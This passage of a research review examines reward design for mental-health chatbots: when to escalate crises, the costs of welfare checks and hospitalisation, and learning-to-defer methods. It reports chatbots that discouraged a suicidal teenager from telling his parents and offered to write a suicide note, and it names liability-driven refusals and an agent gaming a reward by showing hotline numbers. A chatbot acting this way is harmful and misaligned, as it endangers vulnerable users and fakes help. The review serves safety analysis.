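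A reward function that scores every missed crisis as a death therefore greatly overstates the harm. For follow-up calls, it would overstate the harm more than sixtyfold even if all 100 people were certain to attempt suicide, and most people in crisis do not go on to do so. People in crisis are also suffering, and relief within the hour has value whether or not it changes what happens over the year. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review by staff of the American service Crisis Text Line, finds that text services with human counsellors reduce short-term distress, but that there is insufficient evidence that they reduce suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young people.

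A missed crisis can do more harm than the lost referral alone, because the conversation usually continues and the agent may make matters worse. Zuromski and colleagues describe two deaths that followed such conversations. A 14-year-old died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations in which a chatbot discussed suicide with him without encouraging him to talk to professionals or his family. A 16-year-old died in 2025 after a chatbot discouraged him from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts and offered to write a suicide note. Two cases cannot establish how often this happens or what would have happened otherwise, but they do show that continuing the conversation is sometimes worse than not responding. Part of the harm from a miss therefore depends on how the agent behaves when it doesn't escalate, and a developer can reduce that part without changing the escalation threshold.

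### The case against automatic referral

Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, argue that some chatbots respond to crises mainly in ways that protect their developers from liability. These chatbots readily discuss ordinary sadness but answer high-risk questions with a refusal or a standard hotline message. The person may have no better source of help at that moment, or may have already had a bad experience with the hotline. A teenager describing their distress for the first time may take the message as a rejection and not try again.

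Kaveladze and colleagues would rather have the chatbot act like a QPR-trained gatekeeper. It would ask directly about risk, stay supportive before and during a referral, and work out a realistic next step with the person. For example, it might help someone rehearse a call to a crisis line or find a local support group. They still want it to recommend emergency care when appropriate, even if the person objects. Their proposal covers only adults and older adolescents. They therefore disagree with advocates of a low threshold more about what an escalation should consist of than about how often to escalate.

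Their position rests on argument rather than measured harm. The paper discloses that several of the team have worked for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot, and that two work for a company that sells suicide prevention training. Other studies support parts of the argument to different degrees.

The evidence is strongest that giving someone a hotline number often achieves little. Zuromski and colleagues cite one study in which only 4% of chatbot replies to questions about suicide contained evidence-based prevention content. In qualitative research with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis, nobody reported using a crisis line that the chatbot had suggested, and some found the suggestion distressing. Hotlines do seem to reduce callers' immediate risk, but few people take up the offer when it is unconnected to what they were saying, according to evidence cited in *Seeking Late Night Life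 Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025).

Ajmani and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 Americans who had turned to a chatbot in a crisis. Many did so because they had no access to a professional or were afraid of burdening other people. An abrupt referral directs these people to the kind of help they could not get or were avoiding. But Kaveladze and colleagues, who draw on the same survey, report that most respondents also wanted as much help as possible, including referrals elsewhere. The sample was small and came from a mental health charity's website visitors and newsletter readers, who may be unusually willing to seek help. Ajmani and colleagues also interviewed 16 mental health experts, who saw contact with another human as essential in a crisis.

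The evidence on conversations that end too early is thinner. Shankar, Lim and Xu (2026), in *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, reviewed 27 studies and mention one that documented safety rules harming users by ending therapeutic conversations at critical moments. Complaints about poor crisis detection appeared in 21 of the 27. These counts reflect what researchers chose to report, so they can't show which problem is more common among users. Users are also hard to study after a conversation ends, because the record stops there.

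It is plausible that people stop disclosing after an unwanted referral, but this is mostly unmeasured in chatbot users. Fear of hospitalization and stigma are known barriers to seeking help, and Zuromski and colleagues add that suicidal young people may fear that somebody will tell their parents, who are sometimes part of the danger. No study has followed young chatbot users over time to find out whether one unnecessary referral makes them hide the next crisis.

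An unnecessary referral may itself lead to a missed crisis if it makes the person less likely to disclose one later. Suppose a person who did not need a referral has a 5% chance of a real crisis later, and the referral makes them 10 percentage points less likely to tell anyone about it. Each unnecessary referral then causes 0.005 missed crises on average, so 200 of them cause one miss. Even if they did no other harm, the penalty for a miss could be at most 200 times the penalty for an unnecessary referral. If the referral made people 40 points less likely to tell anyone, the limit would be 50 times. A designer who wants a ratio of 500 to 1 is therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that unnecessary referrals hardly affect later disclosure.

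### Police visits and involuntary hospitalization

A welfare check can end in an involuntary hospital stay, and the harms of such stays are better documented than those of a hotline message. Simple comparisons of suicide rates are nearly useless for measuring these harms, because hospitals admit people who are already at high risk. *Beyond risk*, a 2025 opinion article, cites a finding that people admitted for suicidal thoughts or attempts die by suicide in the first three months after discharge at about 200 times the global rate, but this may reflect who is admitted rather than the effects of the stay.

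Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, avoided this problem by studying Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. There, once an official or a doctor approves a request to evaluate someone, police bring that person to an emergency department, where a physician decides whether to hospitalize them against their will. The match between patient and physician is close to random, because each physician takes the most urgent case on the list when they become free. A lenient physician (5th percentile) hospitalizes 64% of the people they evaluate, and a strict one (95th percentile) hospitalizes 93%. Comparing the patients of strict and lenient physicians therefore shows the effect of hospitalization on people about whom physicians would disagree.

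The data covered 16,630 first evaluations of adults under 65 between 2014 and 2023, and about 43% of them were judgement calls in this sense. For that group, hospitalization raised the probability of death by suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a baseline of 1.1%. It raised the probability of a violent crime charge by 2.6 points, from 3.3%. Lost stability may partly explain these increases. Earnings in the following quarter fell by $1,128, or 19%, and more people who had not recently used a homeless shelter began to use one. There was no sign that hospitalization increased people's use of outpatient care.

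In their *Frequently Asked Questions* about the study, Emanuel and colleagues warn against concluding that all involuntary hospitalizations do more harm than good. The result does not apply to people whom every physician would hospitalize. It also comes from one county with a high hospitalization rate, and many of the cases that were judgement calls there might have been clearer elsewhere.

In *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, the writer deBoer rejects even the narrow claim and wants the paper retracted. He objects that 48% of the hospitalized patients had a serious mental illness, compared with 29% of those released. This would invalidate a direct comparison of the two groups, but the study compares patients by how strict their physician was, and the patients' recorded traits did not predict which kind of physician they got. His other objections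 are stronger. A strict physician might also give different advice or make different referrals, and no test can rule that out. Deaths were rare, so the estimate is imprecise, and the paper is a preliminary staff report. The study is good evidence that hospitalization can harm people in borderline cases, though its estimate of the effect's size could be far from the true value.

Hospitalization does seem to help some people. The review *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* describes an analysis of American veterans' health records. Among patients who had attempted suicide within the past day, those who were hospitalized had a lower risk of another attempt over the next year. Hospitalization made no difference for patients who had only suicidal thoughts or whose attempt was two to seven days old. The analysis was not an experiment either, but it suggests that a single probability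 of crisis is a poor basis for deciding on hospitalization, because someone who has just made an attempt may benefit from admission while someone who has thought about suicide for months may not, even if both are in crisis.

Much less is known about the police visit itself. Emanuel and colleagues estimate its effect indirectly, using the fact that the officials who approve requests for an evaluation also differ in strictness, approving from 73% to 95% of calls. Being brought in for evaluation had no statistically significant effect on deaths or violent crime charges. The estimates pointed towards harm but were extremely imprecise, and most people who were brought in were then admitted to hospital, so the effect of being brought in is hard to separate from the effect of admission. These requests came from families, friends and schools. A chatbot's alert might well be wrong more often, because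 it would come from a company that has never met the person.

A rough calculation shows why even a small chance of hospitalization matters. If one welfare check in ten led to a hospital stay like those in the Pittsburgh judgement-call cases, and the stay had the same effect, there would be one extra death for every 1,000 checks. By comparison, at the break-even accuracy in the model by Ross and colleagues, a health system has to flag about 8,500 people for follow-up calls to prevent one death. The one-in-ten rate is a guess, and people whom a chatbot flags may differ greatly from those in the Pittsburgh study. But it is a more plausible guess than assuming that an unnecessary welfare check causes only a few minutes of inconvenience.

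### A separate price for each response

The formula for four costs turns these considerations into thresholds. If a response does a certain amount of harm to everybody who receives it, it is better than doing nothing when the probability of crisis exceeds

harm done by the response / harm the response prevents in a person who is in crisis.

Suppose an average crisis causes 1,000 points of harm if nobody helps. Showing a resource, such as a hotline number, causes 0.05 points of harm by annoying the reader and prevents only 5 points in a crisis, because few people use it. A clinician's call causes 4 points of harm through intrusion and lost trust. If clinicians reach half of the people they call and prevent 17% of the harm in those they reach, a call prevents 85 points in a crisis. A welfare check causes 60 points of harm, including the chance of a needless hospital stay, and prevents 250 in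 a crisis. The 17% is the reduction in attempts that Ross and colleagues used, which is probably generous for a single call. The other numbers are invented, and a real service would have to justify its own estimates.

| Response | Harm to anyone who receives it | Harm prevented in a crisis | Better than nothing above | Better than the next milder response above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing a resource | 0.05 | 5 | 1% | 1% |
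| Clinician's call | 4 | 85 | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Welfare check | 60 | 250 | 24% | 34% |

The last column applies when a service can choose among all three. At a probability of 30%, a welfare check is better than nothing, with a net benefit of 15 points (30% of 250, minus 60), but a call has a net benefit of 21.5. The check becomes the better choice only at 34%, where the extra harm it prevents starts to outweigh the extra harm it does. The thresholds in that column correspond to cost ratios of about 99 to 1, 19 to 1 and 2 to 1. The 20 to 1 ratio that Cerebral's stakeholders chose for a silent review would suit the call in this example, but using it for welfare checks would send the police to a great many people who should have had a phone call.

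The same detector, with the same sensitivity, specificity and PPV, can do good or harm depending on the response it triggers. The system in the earlier example flagged 3,460 people in 100,000 conversations, of whom 475 were in crisis. Showing a resource to everyone flagged has a net benefit of about 2,200 points, and phoning them all has a net benefit of about 26,500. Sending the police to them all does about 88,900 points more harm than good.

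The thresholds are quite sensitive to the harm estimates. If a welfare check prevented 140 points of harm instead of 250, no probability of crisis would justify choosing it over a call. It could still be justified if the clinician phoned and nobody answered, because the call could then prevent nothing and the check would only have to be better than doing nothing. On the original figures, an unanswered call lowers the check's threshold from 34% to 24%, even if it reveals nothing about the person's state. Someone who has nominated a friend for the service to contact, or agreed in advance to a clinician's call, will probably mind that contact less, which lowers both its harm and its threshold.

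People will disagree about the points, partly for moral reasons. Kaveladze and colleagues value autonomy and a response proportionate to the risk. Someone who shares that view might count forced entry into a person's home as a serious wrong even if it causes no measurable injury, and would put more than 60 in the table. Someone who thinks almost any intrusion is worth a small chance of saving a life would put less.

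An agent that can choose among several responses needs a reward function that scores each one separately. If the function applies the same penalty to every false positive, the agent has no reason to prefer showing a hotline number to calling the police. If it also gives full credit for any escalation of a person in crisis, the agent can earn the full reward by showing a number that hardly anyone will ring.

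## How does an agent learn when to defer to a clinician?

A phone call from a clinician prevents little harm if the clinician fails to recognise the crisis. Clinicians recognise some crises more easily than others, so an agent could choose better which conversations to hand over if it could predict which crises clinicians are likely to recognise. Learning to defer means training an agent to decide case by case whether to act itself or pass the case to a human expert.

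### The loss of the whole system

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, score the agent and the expert together, as one system:

system loss = average of [(1 − r) × agent's error cost + r × (expert's error cost + deferral cost)],

where r is 1 if the agent defers and 0 if it acts. Each case adds only one of the two costs, so the average is lowest when the agent picks the smaller expected cost every time. The optimal rule is therefore to defer when the expert's expected error cost plus the deferral cost is smaller than the agent's expected error cost. In the simplest version, where every error costs 1 and deferral is free, the agent defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right.

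For a mental-health agent, acting means carrying on the conversation without a human. As before, p is the probability of a crisis, M the cost of missing one and k the cost of every referral, but now a handoff resolves only a share e of crises. Carrying on still costs p × M on average, while deferring costs k plus p × M × (1 − e) for the crises that the handoff fails to resolve. Deferring is cheaper when

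p > k / (M × e).

When the handoff is perfect (e = 1), the threshold is k / M, as before. Suppose the penalty is 20 for a missed crisis and 1 for a review, and the clinician recognises 80% of crises and resolves every one they recognise. The threshold is then 1 / (20 × 0.8) = 6.25%, compared with 5% for a perfect clinician. For someone with a 5.5% chance of being in crisis, the expected penalty is 1.10 if the agent carries on and 1.22 if it defers, so the agent should not refer this person to this clinician, though it should refer them to a perfect one.

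| Share of crises the handoff resolves | Threshold (M = 20, k = 1) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 80% | 6.25% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 5% | 100% |

The formula takes the quality of the handoff as given, so worse help means fewer referrals. That may seem perverse, but a service can usually improve the handoff. For someone with a 20% chance of being in crisis, raising e from 50% to 80% more than doubles the net benefit of a referral, from 1 to 2.2.

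The value of e depends on whether the clinician reaches the person, recognises the crisis and then does something that helps. If clinicians reach half of the people, recognise 80% of the crises among them and resolve half of those, e is 20% and the threshold is 25%. The clinician's call in the previous table follows the same formula, with an e of 8.5%, because it reaches half the people and prevents 17% of the harm among them.

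Clinicians also raise false alarms. Suppose they wrongly judge 5% of the people who are not in crisis to be in crisis, and each resulting unneeded treatment costs 10. This adds 0.5 to the average cost of referring someone who is not in crisis and raises the threshold in the example from 6.25% to 9.1%.

### Deferring when the model is unsure

A simpler policy is to escalate whenever the model is unsure. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* describes a common version for medical diagnosis. Developers train fifty networks on the same task, average their predicted probabilities and compute the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when the average is 50%. The system refers a patient to a human if the entropy exceeds a set limit.

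Deferring based on uncertainty works badly for crisis detection, because entropy is the same at a 5% probability of crisis as at 95%. A system that deferred everyone between 20% and 80% would not defer the person at 95%, who most needs a human, or the person at 10%, who is above the 6.25% threshold. A chest X-ray model may only need to make a confident diagnosis, but a chatbot that is confident someone is in crisis still cannot do what a clinician would do next.

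Deferring based on uncertainty also ignores whether a clinician would do better. Suppose two people each have a 10% chance of being in crisis, and the model is equally uncertain about both. One sends a vague message to a service that holds their medical records, which mention an earlier attempt. If this person were in crisis, a clinician would recognise it nine times in ten. The other writes anonymously and guardedly, and a clinician would recognise a crisis only three times in ten. With the same reward values as before, referring the first person has a net benefit of 0.8, while referring the second has a net harm of 0.4.

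In *Embracing the uncertainty in human–machine collaboration to support clinical decision-making*, Popat and Ive (2023) trained models to detect depression in 813 hospital discharge summaries. At least two teams of a physician and a researcher labelled each summary, and the majority label was treated as correct. When the model deferred its most uncertain cases to a simulated human, its accuracy on the rest improved. But the combined accuracy of model and human stayed flat, because the simulated human was right about 90% of the time, roughly as often as the model.

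Popat and Ive then ranked cases by the model's uncertainty minus the disagreement among the human labels, so that the human received cases that were hard for the model but easy for people. This raised the combined F1 score by 5.5% at referral rates of up to 20%. The gain depends on predicting where humans will disagree, and they could not train a model to do that reliably with only 73 examples of disagreement. The ranking also leaves the model to handle cases that experts disagree on whenever it is confident. If a service wants humans to handle those cases, they suggest adding the disagreement to the model's uncertainty instead of subtracting it. That seems wiser for suicide risk, since a model may be confident only because it has missed what the humans disagreed about.

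*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that models tend to be less certain about under-represented groups, and that abstaining on uncertain cases can widen the gaps in accuracy between groups. Accounting for the clinician's skill does not remove this problem, because if clinicians are worse at recognising crises in a minority group, e is lower for that group and the optimal rule refers its members less often. A service that notices this should look for clinicians who understand the group better before it accepts the higher referral threshold.

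### Training a classifier and a rejector

An agent has to estimate p and e for a new person from past cases. In 2018, other researchers had posed the problem of deferring to an expert, but Mozannar and Sontag found the first training objective for it that is guaranteed to lead to the optimal rule. Their system has a classifier that gives an answer and a rejector that assigns each case to the classifier or the expert. Each training case contains the input, the right answer y and the expert's answer m.

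Counting errors directly gives an objective that is too hard to optimize, so they treat "defer" as one more possible answer. The network assigns a probability q to each answer, including "defer", and training minimizes

loss = −log q(y) − [m = y] × log q(defer),

where the bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards the network for putting probability on the right answer. The second rewards it for putting probability on deferring, but only in cases that the expert got right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that this loss is consistent, meaning that with enough data and a flexible enough network, minimizing it produces the optimal classifier and rejector. Adopting it takes only one extra output and a new loss function.

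This formula treats all errors as equally bad. Their more general version allows any penalties. In the example above, each past crisis that the clinician recognised becomes a training example for deferring, with a weight of 19 (the penalty of 20 avoided minus the penalty of 1 for deferring). Every other case becomes an example for carrying on, with a weight of 1. The network then learns to defer when 19 × p × e exceeds 1 − p × e, which is the same as p > 1 / (20 × e).

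Crises that the clinician missed therefore count as examples of when the agent should carry on without referring. The arithmetic is correct, because a review that resolves nothing is a waste. But an agent trained on one group of clinicians will learn not to refer the kinds of people those clinicians overlook. A service that later hires better clinicians would have to retrain the agent.

One could instead train the classifier alone, train another model to predict when the expert is right, and defer when the expert seems more likely to be right than the classifier. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail when the models are simple. In their example, an expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases. A simple classifier trained on all the cases fits neither group well. If it is trained together with the rejector, the rejector can send the larger group to the expert and the classifier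 can fit the smaller one. The advantage of joint training should shrink as classifiers become more powerful, although it may persist where data are scarce, as they are for crises. Mozannar and Sontag's tests covered images, hate speech and chest X-rays, in part with simulated experts.

### What later work changed

Calibration was an early concern. In theory, the odds of the "defer" output, q / (1 − q), equal the probability that the expert is right. But a trained network can easily produce a q of 0.6, which implies a probability of 150%. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) credits Verma and Nalisnick (2022) with calibrated objectives for deferral. A service needs such objectives to apply either k / (M × e) or the simpler thresholds.

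*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) allows several experts, each with a fixed fee and a separate penalty for errors. The system picks the expert with the lowest expected total. Suppose a nurse's review has a fee of 1 and resolves 60% of crises, while a psychiatrist's has a fee of 4 and resolves 90%. If the penalty for a missed crisis is 20, the agent should involve the nurse when the probability of a crisis is above 8.3% and go straight to the psychiatrist only when it is above 50%.

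Training such a system normally requires every expert's answer on every case, which would take a lot of clinicians' time. The method of DeSalvo and colleagues asks at most one expert about each training case, choosing cases where the rules still under consideration disagree most. It matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the expert queries. However, it assumes that the right answers are already known, and part of its theory assumes that at least one expert is right on every case, neither of which is safe to assume about suicide risk.

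An expert who is often wrong can still be useful if the errors are predictable. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model whose forecasts are always too warm. The paper's system learns to correct each expert's answers while it learns whom to ask, and a query is worth making when the corrected answer reduces the expected loss by more than the fee. Similarly, a service could correct for a clinician who consistently rates risk one level too high, but it couldn't use this method to repair a phone call that has already gone badly.

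Experts' performance also changes over a working day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity in reading mammograms fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The paper's system adjusts its deferrals to the expert's recent record, and it outperformed standard learning to defer in tests with simulated experts on images, X-rays and hate speech. If tiredness lowered a clinician's e from 80% to 60%, the threshold in the example would rise from 6.25% to 8.3%, though a crisis service would probably do better to give the clinician a break.

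*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that language models trained to withhold uncertain answers seem better mainly because the training improves their answers, not because they choose better when to abstain. Before crediting deferral training for an agent's improvement, a developer should therefore compare the agent with a model that answers equally well but uses an ordinary threshold to decide when to defer.

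### Applications to mental-health text

Few studies of learning to defer use mental-health text. Besides the work on discharge summaries, the closest attempts are two classifiers that can decline to judge a person's suicide risk. Both use posts from the same 500 Reddit users, whom psychiatrists sorted into five levels, from supporting others to having attempted suicide. Neither hands a live conversation over to a clinician.

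Sawhney, Neerkaje and Gaur (2022), in *A Risk-Averse Mechanism for Suicidality Assessment on Social Media*, built a classifier called SASI with an extra output for refraining from a prediction when it is uncertain. They propose sending these uncertain cases to a human with high priority, along with users whom SASI confidently places in the two most severe risk levels, so that the clearest crises also reach a person. But SASI does not estimate how well the human would assess these cases.

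When SASI abstained, its prediction would have been wrong 83% of the time. The abstract overstates this result by claiming that SASI refrains from 83% of incorrect predictions. When it had to judge everyone, SASI was wrong about 52% of users. Abstaining on 15% of users avoided about 12 percentage points of error, or roughly a quarter of its mistakes. It still assigned the wrong level to 39% of users without referring them for review.

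Naseem, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DiGrI*, report that they could not reproduce SASI's results and object that SASI ignores the human who receives the case. They train their own classifier with a loss that adds a penalty for each case it sends to a human, but the penalty is the same whether or not the reviewer would judge that case correctly. This is closer to the older approach of deferring at a constant penalty than to the full system loss.

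DiGrI abstained on 15% of users, and it would have got every one of them wrong. Abstaining only on errors is easy for a classifier that makes so many. With no abstentions, DiGrI put only 25% of users at the right level, while labelling everyone with the most common level would have been right for 34%. Even with the abstentions, 64% of users received a wrong level and no review. Both papers also count a case as handled as soon as it goes to a human, which amounts to assuming that e is 100%.

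Cerebral's live detector used an ordinary threshold, and because the specialists judged the flags themselves, its data cannot show how often they were wrong.

### Disagreement among clinicians

The training loss compares the expert's answer with the one treated as correct. In mental health, that is usually another clinician's judgement, and clinicians often disagree.

For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented mental-health prompts on eight factors. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is a common minimum, and was lowest for suicide and self-harm. They also differed consistently, by up to 1.69 points on five-point scales. In interviews, the psychiatrists explained their ratings by different priorities, such as safety, keeping the person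 engaged or attending to the person's culture.

Yet three psychiatrists in *Beyond the Flag* agreed almost perfectly when they sorted 20 Reddit posts into four levels of suicide risk, and never differed by more than one level. They shared a written rubric, but so did the psychiatrists in the other study, so the task probably explains more of the contrast than the rubric does. Clinicians may agree about how serious a message is and still disagree about the right reply. Twenty posts are too few to be sure, and agreement on the other 496 posts is unknown because only one psychiatrist labelled them.

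Clinicians can also disagree about whether they have enough information to decide. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), two psychiatrists read case notes in stages, and most of their disagreements were about whether a note was sufficient for a diagnosis. Neither psychiatrist was always more cautious than the other. An agent in a conversation similarly has to choose between deciding and asking another question first.

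If clinicians disagree about when a person needs a human, averaging their labels hides how each clinician weighs missed referrals against unnecessary ones. Suppose three clinicians would refer people whose estimated risk is above 3%, 6% and 20%, respectively. An agent trained on the majority view would behave like the second clinician, though nobody would have decided that this clinician's weighting was right. It seems better to have clinicians label how severe the person's state is, which they may agree on, and to set the penalty for each kind of error separately and openly.

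Disagreement between clinicians also distorts e. If a service treats each clinician's own verdict as correct, e is always 100% and the threshold is too low. If it instead checks each verdict against a colleague's, e measures how often colleagues agree, which could be high even if they all overlook the same people.

### Judgements, outcomes and the effect of a referral

Using outcomes instead of judgements does not solve the problem. *Machine learning models boost clinicians' ability to predict suicide risk, study finds* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reports that clinicians' suicide-risk ratings of 89,957 patients at 12 hospitals only moderately predicted emergency visits for a suicide attempt within 90 and 180 days. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgement predicted suicide barely better than chance. But these results concern later attempts, not present crises,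 so they do not give a value for e. Outcomes also mislead when a clinician recognises a crisis and prevents an attempt, because the record then shows a high rating and no attempt, just as it would after a false alarm.

*Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) trains a policy for prescribing antibiotics that can defer to the doctor. Deferring earns the same reward as the doctor's own choice, plus an adjustable bonus that can be made negative to penalize deferral. This works without a separate model of the doctor because the data show how each treatment would have turned out. Mental-health escalation lacks such data because nobody can observe how the same suicidal person would have fared both with and without a clinician's call.

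Deferring to a clinician may also change the person's state. Montreuil and colleagues assume that asking an expert has no effect on the outcome. That is reasonable when the expert gives a second opinion on a stored X-ray, but not when a person learns that the chatbot wants to involve someone else. One respondent in the survey by Ajmani and colleagues was frustrated that the chatbot mostly kept telling them to call a helpline, and went to sleep without calling.

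A clinician's record on stored transcripts can therefore be a poor guide to e in a live handoff. The record may understate e because a clinician who talks with the person can ask questions and consult their history, or overstate it because the person may refuse the call or stop being frank. In the formula, e should be the share of crises that resolve only because of the handoff.

An agent that keeps learning while in use gets clinicians' verdicts only on the people it refers. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* studies learning from this kind of delayed and selective feedback, with a deferral cost that also depends on how busy the experts are. If early handoffs of a certain kind of person go badly, the agent may stop referring such people and then get no evidence that the handoffs have improved. A service could guard against this by having clinicians review a random sample of the conversations the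 agent did not refer. The service could estimate e by offering a call to a random half of the people close to the threshold, where the expected costs of calling and not calling are nearly equal, and comparing how the two groups are doing afterwards.

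## How can escalation be rewarded over a whole conversation?

The formulas so far assume the agent assesses a person once and either refers them or carries on. In a conversation, the agent faces that choice again after every message. It can also ask the person directly whether they are thinking of suicide, or show them a helpline number, and then decide with more information.

A reward function for the whole conversation needs a term for each of these actions. For example:

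reward = − 20 × (crisis left unresolved) − 1 × (calls to a clinician) − 0.05 × (direct questions) − 0.001 × (helpline numbers shown).

The agent loses no points for continuing the conversation, but it loses 20 if the conversation ends with the person in an unresolved crisis. This 20-point penalty has to depend on the person's true state, whether or not they mentioned it. The penalty for showing a helpline number is tiny because, in the earlier table of responses, showing one did almost no harm. Showing a number also prevented only 0.5% of the harm of a crisis, so it should reduce the 20-point penalty by only 0.1. If it cancelled the whole penalty, the agent would show a number to everybody and never call a clinician.

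### What a question is worth

Suppose the agent estimates a 4% probability of a crisis, and that a clinician's call would resolve any crisis. The average penalty is 0.04 × 20 = 0.80 for carrying on and 1.00 for referring at once. If those were the only options, the agent should carry on.

Now suppose the agent asks first and refers only if the answer is yes. If 80% of people in crisis say yes (the question's sensitivity) and 95% of the others say no (its specificity), then of every 100 people like this one, 3.2 are in crisis and say yes, and 4.8 are not in crisis but say yes. The agent therefore refers 8% of people, for an average penalty of 0.08. Another 0.8% are in crisis but say no, which adds 0.008 × 20 = 0.16. Asking the question adds 0.05, so the total penalty is 0.29, far below either alternative.

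The question is useful because the answer changes what the agent does next. A yes raises the probability of a crisis from 4% to 40%, and a no lowers it to 0.9%, on either side of the 5% threshold for a referral. At very low or very high probabilities, the answer matters less:

| Probability of crisis | Carry on | Ask, and refer only after a yes | Refer at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
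| 4% | 0.80 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 2.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 5.00 | 1.29 | 1.00 |

Two thresholds now replace the single threshold of 5%. The agent should carry on below about 0.7%, ask a question between about 0.7% and 19%, and refer at once above about 19%. The single-decision rule would refer someone at 10% immediately, but the agent should now ask them a question first.

The 80% is the least certain number here, since people often hide suicidal thoughts. But even if only 30% of people in crisis said yes, asking first would carry a penalty of 0.67, still less than the penalty for carrying on. The break-even point is about 13%. If 80% did say yes, asking would beat carrying on until the penalty for the question rose from 0.05 to 0.56, more than half the penalty for a referral.

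Asking the question a second time gives much less information than asking it the first time, because someone who hides a crisis once will probably hide it again. An agent that treated the two answers as independent would lower its estimate of the probability of a crisis from 0.9% to about 0.2% after a second no, when the true probability may have barely changed.

### Deferring now or one message later

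Waiting can also give the agent more information, because people often say more as they go on. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the choice of when to escalate as an optimal-stopping problem, in which waiting may show whether help is needed, but something irreversible may happen first. In a chat, the person may close the app before the agent escalates.

Suppose the next message would settle whether the person is in crisis. If the probability of a crisis is 10%, referring now carries a penalty of 1.00. Waiting carries an average penalty of 0.10 if the person stays, because one in ten will need a referral, and 2.00 if they leave. Waiting is therefore better unless the chance that they leave is above 47%. If the probability of a crisis is 50%, the average penalty for waiting is 0.50 if they stay and 10 if they leave, so the agent should wait only if the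 chance that they leave is below about 5%.

Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, turned this comparison into a training method. At each step, it estimates how the patient will fare in the long run if the expert acts now and if the agent acts now, allowing for further deferrals later in both cases. The agent defers if

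P(value if the agent acts now < value if the expert acts now − c) > τ,

where c is the cost of deferring and τ is a safety threshold. The probability comes from uncertainty about how patients change over time. The method samples many plausible models of this from past data and counts the share of them in which deferring now is better by more than c. Joshi and colleagues suggest that clinicians set c, with a lower value in critical care than in chronic illness.

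In the simplest test of the method, a simulated patient moves through eight states over 15 steps. One state is harmful, and the agent tends to make bad choices in three of the states that lead to it. The method learned to defer in those three states, before any harm had occurred. A version that considered only the immediate reward deferred after the patient had entered the harmful state. The full method scored 8.0 while deferring at about half of the steps. The expert alone scored 5.5, and the agent alone scored −1.8. Mozannar and Sontag's learning-to-defer method, which was designed for single decisions, scored 6.4.

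The method also did well on a diabetes simulator and on records of HIV treatment, though in one of the two HIV comparisons its lead over always deferring was within the margin of error. The "experts" in these tests were learned policies or standard drug regimens, and none of the tests involved conversation. The framework also lets the agent take over again after the expert has acted for one step, but a clinician who has just phoned someone in crisis would not normally hand them back to a chatbot after one exchange.

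Using τ also requires care. Suppose one in ten plausible models predicts disaster if the agent carries on, and the other nine predict a slight benefit. With τ at 50%, the agent carries on, even though the average over all ten may strongly favour deferring. A service that counts a miss as 20 times as bad as a referral would need to set τ low or compare averages instead.

### The sign of λ

A simpler approach is the adjustable bonus for deferring in the antibiotic study from the previous section, *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*:

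r(defer) = r(a) + λ,

where a is what the doctor would do. If λ is zero, the agent defers when it expects the doctor to do better than it would. If λ is positive, the agent also defers to a doctor who would do slightly worse. If λ is negative, the doctor has to be better by more than the size of λ, which makes −λ a deferral cost.

The researchers tested only bonuses from 0 to 0.10, because they wanted the algorithm to overrule doctors rarely, to avoid tiring them with alerts. Even 0.10 is large on their scale, where an ineffective antibiotic lost 0.92 points and an unnecessarily broad one lost 0.08. With that bonus, the algorithm would defer to a doctor even when it was sure that the doctor would choose too broad a drug. As the bonus rose, the algorithm deferred more often and kept the cases that doctors handled worst. When it deferred 45% of cases, it prescribed ineffective antibiotics in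 the remaining cases at a rate 2.0 percentage points lower than the doctors'. When it deferred 85%, the rate was 3.1 points lower.

A mental-health agent starts from the opposite position, because it handles everyone by default and clinicians are scarce. With a penalty of 20 for a miss and a clinician who resolves every crisis, a λ of −1 gives the familiar threshold of 5%. If a team copied the formula and kept λ positive, the agent would refer everyone, as long as it expected the clinician to do no harm. The team would also need to add a constant to every reward, because the proof that this training method finds the best policy requires rewards of zero or more. Adding the constant does not change which action is best.

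### Rationing therapist time in pain treatment

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can decide how much human contact a patient gets comes from a randomized trial in chronic back pain, *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, Newman and colleagues, 2022). The trial offered 278 patients of the US veterans' health system ten weeks of CBT by phone. The comparison group had a 45-minute call with a therapist every week. For the other group, an algorithm chose each week between a 45-minute call, a 15-minute call and a recorded message from the therapist.

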